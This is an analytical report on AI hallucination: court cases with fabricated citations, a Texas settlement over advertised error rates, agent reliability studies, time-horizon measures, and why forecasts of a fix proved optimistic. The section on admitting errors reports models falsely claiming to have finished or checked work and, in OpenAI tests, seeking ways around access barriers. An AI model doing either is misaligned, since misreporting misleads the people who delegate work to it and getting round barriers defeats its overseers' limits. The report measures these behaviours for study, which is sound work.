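The list had 206 cases on July 10, 2025, as MPR News (2025) reported, and 1,455 on May 17, 2026. By October 10, 2026, it had 2,184, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. It grew by about four cases a day between the first two dates and five a day between the last two. Some of the additions may be older decisions that Charlotin found late.

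Most entries concern people without a lawyer. Vaquill's analysis of the 1,492 American cases found 885 involving self-represented litigants and 587 involving lawyers. The lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in just over nine months of 2026. Only 116 of the 587 record a professional sanction, and the median sum is $3,000 among entries that give one. In most of the 587 cases, nobody established which AI tool the lawyer had used. Of the 117 entries that name a tool, about half mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers.

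A Delaware court recently sanctioned a lawyer whose corrected brief still contained false descriptions of cases. In January 2026 the defendants in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees, complained to the court that the other side's brief included made-up quotations and points of law that no court had laid down. A day later the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that he had revised the brief with AI and had not verified the citations, and he filed a new version. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the new version removed the quotation marks but still misdescribed the cases, which were real. The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees in using AI. According to Brinsa, the court ordered him to pay $2,500 himself and did not sanction the firm.

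### Why more cases need not mean more errors

A case enters the database only if someone uses AI for a filing, the AI makes an error, the user misses it, an opponent or judge notices, the court writes about it, and Charlotin hears of the decision. The count can rise because any of these becomes more common. In the invented example below, the AI improves but the count still rises 36-fold.

| | First year | Later year |
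|---|---|---|
| Court filings | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Filings written with AI | 1,000 | 18,000 |
| AI-written filings with an invented citation | 50 (5%) | 360 (2%) |
| Share of those that reach the database | 10% | 50% |
| New entries | 5 | 180 |

The growth in use is an estimate by Anand Shah of MIT and Joshua Levy of the University of Southern California. They ran 1,600 randomly chosen court documents through a commercial detector of AI writing, which flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from 2026, according to *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026). Detectors make mistakes, and Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that this one's accuracy test didn't include legal text. But other evidence also suggests growing use. Stanford HAI reported in November 2026 that more than a third of the year's civil suits in two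 California counties, excluding debt collection, showed signs of AI use. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of summer associates at law firms used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier.

Detection has become easier too. The Free Law Project, the nonprofit where Hicks works, has free software that checks the citations in a brief against a database of more than 18 million and flags any it can't find. Opposing lawyers also have a reason to look. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reported that a federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his AI-generated citations. Charlotin's database also brings in cases because it is well known and he invites readers to send him any he has missed.

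The count could also fall simply because the remaining errors are harder to catch. Search tools tend to replace invented citations with real ones that don't support the claim, as HalluHard's research questions showed.

The database does show that hallucination still matters in practice. Matthew Lee, an English barrister, knew of two or three British cases in February 2025 and expected better technology to have largely ended the problem by now. In October 2026 his own list, which includes suspected and disputed cases, reached 100. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) concludes that he "was proved wrong". He was wrong about the courts' workload, but his list doesn't measure whether the technology improved.

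### Pieces Technologies and one in 100,000

Magesh and colleagues warned legal AI companies that the law limits what they may claim in advertisements. The first American regulator to act on a published hallucination rate pursued a medical company, Pieces Technologies of Dallas, whose software drafts summaries of patients' records for doctors and nurses. The company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000, which is the same figure.

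In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies. His office alleged that the company's advertised figures were "likely inaccurate" and that advertising them "may have violated" the state's law on deceptive trade practices, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. At least four major Texas hospitals used the product. By then Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. If the advertised rate was a share of summaries, it allowed for severe hallucinations in at most 54 of them. Confirming a rate that low would require checking hundreds of thousands of summaries.

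Pieces denied wrongdoing. It told the HIPAA Journal that it "has accurately set forth its hallucination rate" and that Paxton's press release misrepresented the agreement. According to Healthcare Dive, the company also stressed that the agreement was not a financial settlement. The agreement is an "assurance of voluntary compliance", in which a company accepts conditions without admitting a violation, so it does not establish how often the software was wrong.

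The conditions last five years, though the attorney general can lift them after one if the company asks. Pieces must clearly disclose what its accuracy metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. It must also make sure hospital staff know how far to rely on the product, according to Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement*. The first condition would have changed much of the marketing in this field, because a hospital can't interpret "severe" or "critical" until it knows who decides which errors qualify.

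Courts have so far held mainly the users responsible. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, which Thomson Reuters now owns. Its original maker had advertised that the assistant "does not make up facts". The federal appeals court wrote that the risk of errors remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers", as quoted by Vaquill. Two months later, in *Lnu v. Blanche*, another appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It added that lesser penalties might have been enough if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they tried to correct the filing. Lawmakers in several parts of the United States are now discussing who should pay when a chatbot gives bad legal advice to someone without a lawyer to check it.

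## Reliability of agents on repeated and multi-step tasks

Most tests of factual accuracy put each question to a system once and report an average. This is a poor guide for someone who gives an agent the same kind of job every day, or one job with dozens of steps, and who needs to know how likely the agent is to succeed every time or to complete all the steps without a mistake that spoils the result.

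### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose an agent has a probability p of completing a task and makes k independent tries. Researchers use two measures:

- pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ
- pass^k, the chance of success in all k tries = pᵏ

With a success rate of 90% and eight tries, pass@k is 99.999999% and pass^k is 43%. Both figures describe the same agent.

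Pass@k suits tasks where a good result is easy to recognise. A programmer with a set of automatic tests can let an agent try eight times and keep a version that passes. A patient who gets eight answers about a drug, one of them false, has no similar test to identify the false one. Pass^k is more useful for a customer service agent, because each try may involve a different customer and every failure affects one of them.

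The 43% figure holds only if the tries are independent and every task is equally hard. The two imaginary assistants from the discussion of capability and reliability, each 90% accurate, show how much these assumptions matter.

| | Average success | At least one success in 8 | Success in all 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails one time in ten on any task | 90% | Almost 100% | 43% |
| Always fails on the same tenth of tasks | 90% | 90% | 90% |

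METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on each of the mixed tasks, it would succeed in all six runs on about 34% of all the tasks and at least once on about 66%. An agent with a 50% chance on every task would have the same average success rate, but it would succeed in all six runs on about 2% of the tasks and at least once on about 98%.

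### How small errors compound

If every step of a task has to be right, the chance of finishing without an error is the product of the chances for each step. With 99% accuracy per step, an agent gets through 50 steps without an error

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%

of the time. To reach 90% over the same 50 steps, it would need to be right on about 99.8% of them.

This calculation is too pessimistic because it assumes that agents never repair their mistakes. An agent that writes a faulty line of code can run the program, read the error message and try again. The table shows how the 61% changes if an agent repairs some of its errors before they do damage and the repairs introduce no new ones.

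| Share of errors repaired | Chance that no error survives 50 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| Half | 78% |
| 80% | 90% |
| 95% | 98% |

METR researchers including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) attributed models' growing ability to complete long tasks mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. An agent can therefore become much more reliable over a long task without making fewer mistakes at each step.

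However, an agent has to notice an error before it can repair it. Software often fails visibly, but a false date in a research report doesn't produce an error message. If an agent misreads a paper at step 5 and builds an argument on it, each later step may look sound. Fan and colleagues found a simple version of this problem in conversations, where models sometimes repeated an incorrect reference from their own earlier replies. Success at repairing code is therefore only weak evidence that an agent will catch its own factual errors.

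### The Princeton study of agent reliability

The most detailed attempt to measure reliability separately from accuracy is a study by Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University, first released in February 2026. They later revised it for a machine learning conference, correcting a mistake that readers had found in their account of outcome consistency. The revised version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from early 2024 models such as GPT-4 Turbo to 2026 models including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

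Rabanser and colleagues used two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, an agent handles customer service for an airline, talking to simulated customers and changing bookings or issuing refunds. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

They calculated twelve measures, grouped under their four parts of reliability.

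- For consistency, they ran every task five times under the same conditions. They compared the outcomes, the actions the agent took and their order, and the amount of computing time and money it used.
- For robustness, they reworded each task in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats and field names. The score is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1.
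- For predictability, they asked the agent after each task how confident it was and compared its answer with the result.
- For safety, a model grader looked for broken rules, such as a wrong refund or a booking changed without an identity check, and rated how much harm each could do.

The main predictability score is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that is 90% confident scores 0.99 if it succeeds and 0.19 if it fails. The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare but disastrous failure.

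Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, which is closer to the work of a research assistant. The leading models from all three developers had similar scores.

The measures moved in different directions. Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models, and the newest models broke far fewer rules. Outcome consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action across runs but in a different order. Most handled a broken tool well, but many did worse when someone reworded the request.

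The measure most relevant to hallucination is whether an agent's confidence is higher when it succeeds than when it fails. Scores on this measure improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where they fell for some of the newest models. So an agent can be well calibrated on average and still give its user little help in deciding which results to check.

#### Objections to the study

The improvement is small partly because of how consistency is scored. The outcome measure, (2p − 1)², gives an agent the same score for always failing as for always succeeding. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all the runs agree, 0.36 if one differs and 0.04 if two do. An agent that goes from no successes in five to four is much more useful, but its score on that task drops from 1 to 0.36. Rising accuracy can therefore lower measured consistency for a while, as the agent starts to succeed in most runs of tasks it used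 to fail every time.

Part of the overall score also had little room to rise. Most models already scored close to the maximum when tools failed or formats changed, and those two measures make up two-ninths of the overall score.

Both points make the flat overall trend weaker evidence than the individual findings, but neither explains current models' low consistency or why their confidence did not separate good results from bad on GAIA. The study also used only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, for each set of tasks, and better software might give steadier results.

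Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect model would be reliable, since a model that is always right is also consistent, but they point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Two imperfect agents with equal accuracy can be very different to work with. They also argue that how reliable an agent must be depends on whether someone checks its output first. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but it would be unacceptable if nobody did.

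The newest models in the study came out before GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI has published Astra's results on a measure close to the study's safety measure. In simulated office work with the default user safeguards, OpenAI found that Astra caused an unwanted outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 3.0% of cases, compared with 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This continues the safety improvement the Princeton researchers saw, but the figures don't show whether Astra gives the same result when it runs a task five times.

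### Time horizons and the 50% threshold

METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an agent should succeed at a given rate. It doesn't mean how long the agent can work alone. METR has skilled people complete the tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then fits a curve to the agent's results:

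chance of success = 1 / (1 + (T/H)^β)

Here T is the time a human takes to complete a task, H is the 50% horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, up from about an hour in March 2025. These figures are for 50% success, so a model with a 27-hour horizon should fail about half of the tasks that take a person 27 hours.

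Horizons are much shorter at stricter success thresholds. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These two points determine the curve, with β at about 0.8, which can then be extended to higher success rates.

| Required success rate | GPT-5's time horizon | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
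| 80% | 25 minutes | METR |
| 90% | About 9 minutes | Calculated from the curve |
| 99% | About 30 seconds | Calculated from the curve |

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace to the 50% horizon. If so, the 80% horizon reaches any given length a fixed time after the 50% horizon does. GPT-5's two horizons differ by a factor of 5.5, or about two and a half doublings, which take about nine months at the current pace. By the same reasoning, the 99% horizon would lag by more than two years. An agent that can do a day's work half the time is therefore probably more than a few weeks away from doing it dependably.

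The 99% figure is only a rough guide. METR doesn't publish one because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. If 1% of the tasks were impossible, even a flawless agent could complete only 99% of them.

The curve may also have the wrong shape. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for the systems as tasks that take 30 minutes. An agent that succeeds on 80% of 25-minute tasks might therefore do little better on three-minute ones, and GPT-5's true 90% horizon could be well under nine minutes.

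The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizons of individual models. When *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were all too high or all too low by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

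#### Agents on real work

Unlike METR's tasks, office work is often neither self-contained nor scorable by software. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's own researchers use coding agents. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed without human help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model), so an overall average would be of little use to researchers doing either kind of work.

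Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used company data to estimate the length of task that AI models can complete with 80% success. His ratios imply about 12 minutes for work inside OpenAI and 9 minutes for work inside Google. Estimates based on the same models' benchmark scores were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

Naam converts general benchmark scores to METR's scale indirectly, so his exact ratios are uncertain. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible, an objection he discusses. If at most a fifth were possible, no agent could reach 80% success, however short the tasks. Still, the conversion alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Hong (2026) also tested agents on real work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* She gave six models tasks from her employer, the research organisation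 Epoch AI, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

People also fix some of the agents' errors. Fortune (2026) reported in September that when OpenAI's agents worked on a task for four to eight hours and succeeded, a person had intervened at least once in most cases. A success rate that includes such tasks measures what a person and an agent achieve together, so it can't show how many false statements the agent would have left in place without help.

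### Research agents and long reports

A research agent searches many times and writes a report that may contain dozens of citations. Small error rates compound here too, because each citation is another chance for error. The table is for a report with 60 cited statements, assuming errors are independent.

| Share of cited statements that the source doesn't support | Expected number in the report | Chance that the report has none |
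|---|---|---|
| 30% | 18 | Practically zero |
| 5% | 3 | 5% |
| 1% | 0.6 | 55% |

The 30% in the top row is close to what Fan and colleagues measured in late 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5 with search on research questions, although they tested conversational replies rather than long reports. Newer models may do much better, but cutting the rate to 5% would remove 15 of the 18 bad citations and still leave at least one in nearly every report. For a report to have a 90% chance of containing none, the agent could misuse a source only about once in 570 citations.

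Whether that standard is reasonable depends on how the report is used. Someone reading for background can tolerate three weak citations in 60, but a lawyer who files the report as a brief can't, because a court may impose a sanction over a single false description of a case. A score that gives partial credit for the 57 good citations is the wrong measure for that lawyer. A test that gives no credit to work with any serious hallucination is closer to the court's standard, but it would hide the improvement from 18 errors to three.

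### Admitting that something went wrong

Agents also make false statements about their own work. If a search fails and the agent writes the report without mentioning the failure, the reader will assume the agent looked things up. Even if every sentence is true, the reader has been misled about the evidence behind the report.

OpenAI gave models tasks that normally require a search, but made the search tool unavailable. A model failed if its final message didn't acknowledge the problem. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra failed a tenth as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. A related coding test measured how often models falsely reported that they had finished an action, checked a result or left work running in the background. Astra did so a quarter as often as Sol.

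These are large improvements in behaviour that matters to anyone who delegates work, but like OpenAI's other relative figures, the ratios don't show how often the failures still occur. OpenAI chose the coding tasks because they tend to provoke dishonest reports, and it ran both tests without the standard instructions its products include to discourage such behaviour. Users of those products should therefore see failures less often than OpenAI did in these tests.

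Models can also try to get around an obstacle when they should stop and report it. In another OpenAI test, models ran into barriers such as a message denying them access to a file. Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built the test after it had finished training Astra, so Astra's lower rate can't come from practice on the test.

The GPT-6.2 models, released next, partly reversed the progress in reporting obstacles. They failed to mention obstacles more often than Astra in two of OpenAI's tests, though they scored about the same as Astra on most of the company's other alignment tests. A user who trusted Astra's reports of its work would have had no reason to expect this change from the newer models' better scores on other work. Codex includes instructions that reduce these omissions, so a company that runs the same models in its own software may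 need to add similar instructions and test them itself.

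## Why announcements run ahead of measurements

Most of the forecasts from 2023 and 2024 that gave a date said hallucination would be entirely or mostly gone by the end of 2025. Tests since then have found fewer errors in many areas, but the errors have not disappeared. This gap has six plausible explanations. Several could be true at once, but each leads to a testable prediction.

### Loose definitions

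The word "solved" may have meant less than readers assumed, as with the 20% error rate that Marcus attributed to Suleyman. If loose wording is the main problem, the gap should close once forecasters name a test and a threshold, but few do. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) complain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that public debates about AI "rarely culminate in precise, falsifiable forecasts", so they collect such forecasts every month from 339 experts.

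In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) recommend rewriting a vague prediction as one that evidence could refute, and warn that the new version often rules out much less. Habib's "within a year" could become "within a year, a leading model with search will fail on fewer than 5% of SimpleQA's questions". GPT-5 Thinking barely met that standard about four months after his deadline, but few people would call hallucination solved on that basis.

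The Metaculus question about a fivefold reduction is the best evidence against this explanation. Its terms were precise, and forecasters were still far too optimistic. Vague wording makes a failed forecast hard to identify, but it doesn't explain why forecasters erred on the optimistic side.

### The best setting and the usual one

Developers may announce results from their best setting on tests they chose, while most people use the default setting and ask their own questions. OpenAI states in *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) that it ran its main evaluations at high reasoning effort, "the upper bound of what a user might experience". Few users came close to that setting. Altman said that the share of free users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24% (Willison, 2025). On launch day, the software that chose a model for each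 question broke, and Altman admitted in another post quoted by Willison that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result.

In December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatically switching free users to a reasoning model, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a help page from autumn 2026, lists GPT-5.6 Luna as the free default and GPT-5.6 Sol as unavailable to free users. In OpenAI's August tests, Luna reduced errors about half as much as Sol on representative and user-flagged conversations.

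Developers can also choose which results to publish. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and chance moved each score by a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. Only 22 points separated the top four companies on the Arena in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

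Several of Singh's co-authors work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has also criticised the Llama 4 results. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes him as saying that they were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Meta has disputed accusations that it tuned special versions for the leaderboard or trained on test questions.

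*The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, found that 22 took at least some rival models' scores from other reports, where the test conditions may have differed. Only eight reran the rival models under one setup, and only eight included any third-party evaluation. A missing score is harder to interpret because, as *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes, developers may drop a test because nearly every leading model now does well on it, because it costs too much to run, or for strategic reasons.

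*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a direct test for gaming and selective reporting. The researchers estimated models' capabilities from benchmarks that leading developers had reported at least once, and again from benchmarks they had never reported. If developers were tuning their models to the first group, or publishing only flattering scores, the models should look much stronger on it. The models looked only 0.12 units stronger, less than three months' progress at the rate the researchers measured, and the difference was not statistically significant.

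This is good evidence against large-scale gaming of capability scores, but it doesn't address the gap between high-effort and default settings. Some announcements do concern the default. In May 2026, OpenAI promoted GPT-5.5 Instant as a more accurate default for all ChatGPT users, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). If the default is improving too, the choice of setting can't explain all of the gap between announcements and measurements.

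### Early promises and their cost

Companies can win customers and investors with a promise long before its deadline, and they lose little if they break it. If this incentive drives the forecasts, people who sell AI should be more optimistic than people who don't. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the expert panel, found that industry leaders were far more optimistic about AI's speed and impact than the experts or the public.

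Failing to deliver a promised fix has few consequences because a wrong prediction is much harder to call deceptive than a specific claim about an existing product. Texas could act against Pieces Technologies because the company had advertised a specific error rate for a product on sale. Forecasters can still choose to check their own records. The State of AI Report grades its own forecasts on its *Predictions* page, and of 69 so far, 33 were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong.

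Armstrong and Sotala examined a related suspicion about 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Many fell 15 to 25 years ahead, close enough to make a researcher's work seem important but too far off to be refuted during that researcher's career. The paper's better-known finding, that experts' predictions looked the same as other people's, was a mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) showed that the pair had apparently mistaken a spreadsheet column on how each prediction was made for one on who was an expert, and they agreed. When Armstrong recounted, 36% of all the predictions still fell 10 to 25 years ahead, as did 54% of those from researchers working on general AI.

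Forecasts about hallucination don't fit this pattern, because their deadlines ranged from three months to about two years. If anything protected the forecasters from being proved wrong, it was vague wording rather than distant deadlines.

The main problem with the incentive explanation is that it doesn't fit every case. Pichai and Daniela Amodei had products to sell, but both declined to promise a fix. Metaculus users had no product to promote and lost points for being wrong, yet they were also too optimistic. Industry leaders may also believe what they say, perhaps because optimists are more likely to start AI companies or because the leaders have seen unreleased work.

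### A preference for answers

Developers may know how to reduce errors but choose not to because users want answers. Altman came close to saying this in 2023, after his forecast in Delhi. He told the head of Salesforce that a company could make its models say nothing they were not completely sure of, but that the result "won't have the magic that people like so much" (ITPro, *OpenAI's Sam Altman*). If this explanation is right, error rates should fall more slowly in popular products than in research models, and companies should make their models refuse less often even when that adds errors. NewsGuard's audits fit the second prediction.

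Other evidence is less direct. OpenAI wrote at GPT-5's launch that making a model less flattering can reduce user satisfaction. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that leaderboards like Chatbot Arena seem to measure how persuasive typical users find an answer, which would favour a fluent guess over an admission of ignorance. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, most people don't want to wait minutes for an answer that is often better. But this doesn't show that they prefer a guess to "I don't know". Cost, the reason given in Gizmodo's headline, is a simpler explanation for a fast default.

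Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is a counterexample. Its results on AA-Omniscience show that at least one large company was willing to release a model that often declines to answer. Whether users will put up with this on everyday questions is unknown.

### Harder tasks

People may give better models harder work. If so, they would keep seeing errors even as the error rate on any fixed set of tasks fell. A US export control order allowed a test of this in 2026. It cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days from June 12, and most Fable 5 users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 10.8 points lower on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro.

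Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 Fable 5 users and compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. The study measured the share of pull requests (proposed code changes) that developers merged into a project within a week. Access to Fable 5 raised this share by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3). Across five other model upgrades, the share changed by an estimated −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to 0.2).

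Hua checked whether the merge rate stayed flat because developers had moved on to harder tasks. After the upgrades, pull requests did not have longer descriptions, mention more files or propose new features more often. Hua suspects instead that the older models could already do the work developers were giving them. Something similar could happen with factual questions. If a new model halves errors about obscure court cases, a person who only asks about famous ones will hardly notice.

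The study doesn't rule out a slower shift to harder work, because its upgrade comparison covered only the week before and the week after each release. The merge rate also had little room to rise, since developers were already merging about 95% of their pull requests. They nearly always did so without anyone else's approval, so a merge shows that the author was satisfied with the code but doesn't establish that it was correct.

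Growing use can also keep errors visible, even if the tasks stay equally difficult, and it fits the court data better than a move to harder tasks does.

### Extrapolating from capability to reliability

Someone who has watched models go from school mathematics to olympiad problems in a few years might expect false statements to disappear as quickly. If forecasters reason this way, they should predict capability reasonably well and be too optimistic about reliability. The table shows how well 421 people forecast AI progress for 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

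| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

One group of forecasters was close on two tests, too optimistic on one, and too cautious on the other two and on revenue. On Metaculus, forecasters were too cautious about a significant improvement in factual accuracy and too optimistic about a fivefold cut in hallucinations. Together these results match the prediction, although they come from different groups of forecasters and only one question was about a large fall in errors.

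Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress by "grind", meaning steady work and money, from progress that needs a new insight. People can predict progress by grind fairly well, but a forecaster first has to show that grind is enough to solve the problem. Habib at least tried to show this, by arguing that models already have information about which of their answers are reliable. Suleyman's second forecast also predicted progress by grind, since it relied on many small gains.

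Extrapolation can be a reasonable method. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that in a 2022 tournament, individual experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) failed to beat a simple rule that continued existing trends. If this explanation is right, the mistake was extending the wrong trend. In 2023 nobody had a long series of comparable hallucination rates to extend. The explanation is a guess about how people like Altman reasoned, since he gave no calculation for his two-year forecast.

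### The case that the gap is overstated

Error rates on many fixed tests have fallen a long way. At GPT-5's launch in August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 Thinking made about one-sixth as many hallucinations as o3 on two public tests of long factual answers. The standard GPT-5 model's replies, with web search and on prompts resembling ordinary ChatGPT use, were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about images, o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

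The sixfold cut came five weeks after Metaculus's deadline for a fivefold one. It wouldn't have settled that question, because the baseline was o3 rather than GPT-4, and o3 hallucinated more than its predecessor on a test about people. Still, it suggests that some optimists may have been right about the direction and even the size of the change, but expected it too soon.

Forecasters can also expect too little of new technology, and they have been far too cautious about AI. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by then at 2.3%, and experts had put it at 8.6%. The same tournament's forecasters overestimated climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but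 the machines captured only 0.01 million.

Bender's statement, "This isn't fixable", was also a prediction. Armstrong and Sotala count claims of impossibility as predictions, and *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) assesses the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of AI alongside Ray Kurzweil's optimistic forecasts. Bender's statement had no date or threshold, so it is as hard to score as Altman's. If she meant that some errors would remain, she has been right so far, but the same prediction would be right about encyclopedias. If she meant that chatbots would stay too unreliable for the uses companies proposed, her prediction now looks much weaker for short factual questions with search than for unchecked legal briefs.

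### Which explanations the evidence can separate

The evidence is strongest for the difference between announced and usual settings, because OpenAI's own pages document it. Researchers could easily measure its effect on factual errors by asking the free default and the best model at high effort the same questions. Hua's results are evidence against a quick shift to harder tasks, at least in programming. The Metaculus forecast shows that people can be too optimistic about hallucination even when the terms are clear and they have nothing to sell. This makes mistaken extrapolation more plausible, but one question can't establish it.

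Sales motives and sincere optimism are much harder to tell apart, because an executive would make the same public forecast in either case. Private forecasts would help, as would bets large enough that losing would hurt. Marcus says he offered both Suleyman and Hoffman a bet, but people turn down bets for many reasons besides doubting their own claims. Users' dislike of abstentions is just as hard to separate from the cost of running better models. A company could separate them by giving similar groups of users two versions of one model, one of which declines to answer more often, and seeing which group keeps coming back.

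## How to track a promised fix against error rates

Suppose a company announces in January 2027 that its search assistant will make half as many factual errors by the end of the year. This promise is clearer than most real ones because it includes a deadline and an amount, but it doesn't specify the test, the denominator or the version of the assistant. Anyone who plans to check the promise in December should settle those points in January.

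### The procedure

1. Record the promise. Write down who made it, when, in what words, which products and tasks it covers, and the deadline. Save a copy of the page, because companies edit them, as OpenAI did with its hallucination figure for GPT-6 Astra.
2. Fix the measure and the threshold before looking at any results. "Half as many errors" could refer to questions, replies or single claims. If the speaker gave no threshold, choose a lenient one and a strict one. A tester who chooses afterwards can usually find a version that the company passes, or one that it fails.
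3. Choose questions that the developer hasn't seen. Include some that people really ask and some hard ones, and don't collect them from one model's known failures.
4. Record the model version, the date, the reasoning effort, the language, whether search was on, and whether the account was free or paid. Test the default settings even if the company advertises its best ones.
5. Count correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, and save every reply. The company may withdraw the old version before the deadline, and then the saved replies are the only baseline.
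6. Repeat the test on a schedule, such as every three months, with one round at the deadline.
7. Publish a verdict under each reading without changing the thresholds. If the promise comes true late, record the date.

Step 3 involves a compromise, because publishing a test's questions lets outsiders inspect them but also lets developers train on them. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its AA-Omniscience questions and keeps the rest private. When it launched version 1.1 in October 2026, the average net score of 86 models differed by only 0.2 points between the public and private questions. The public questions were newly published, so this mainly shows that the two sets were equally hard. The difference also serves as a baseline, so if scores on the public questions later rise above those on the private ones, training on the public questions is a likely reason.

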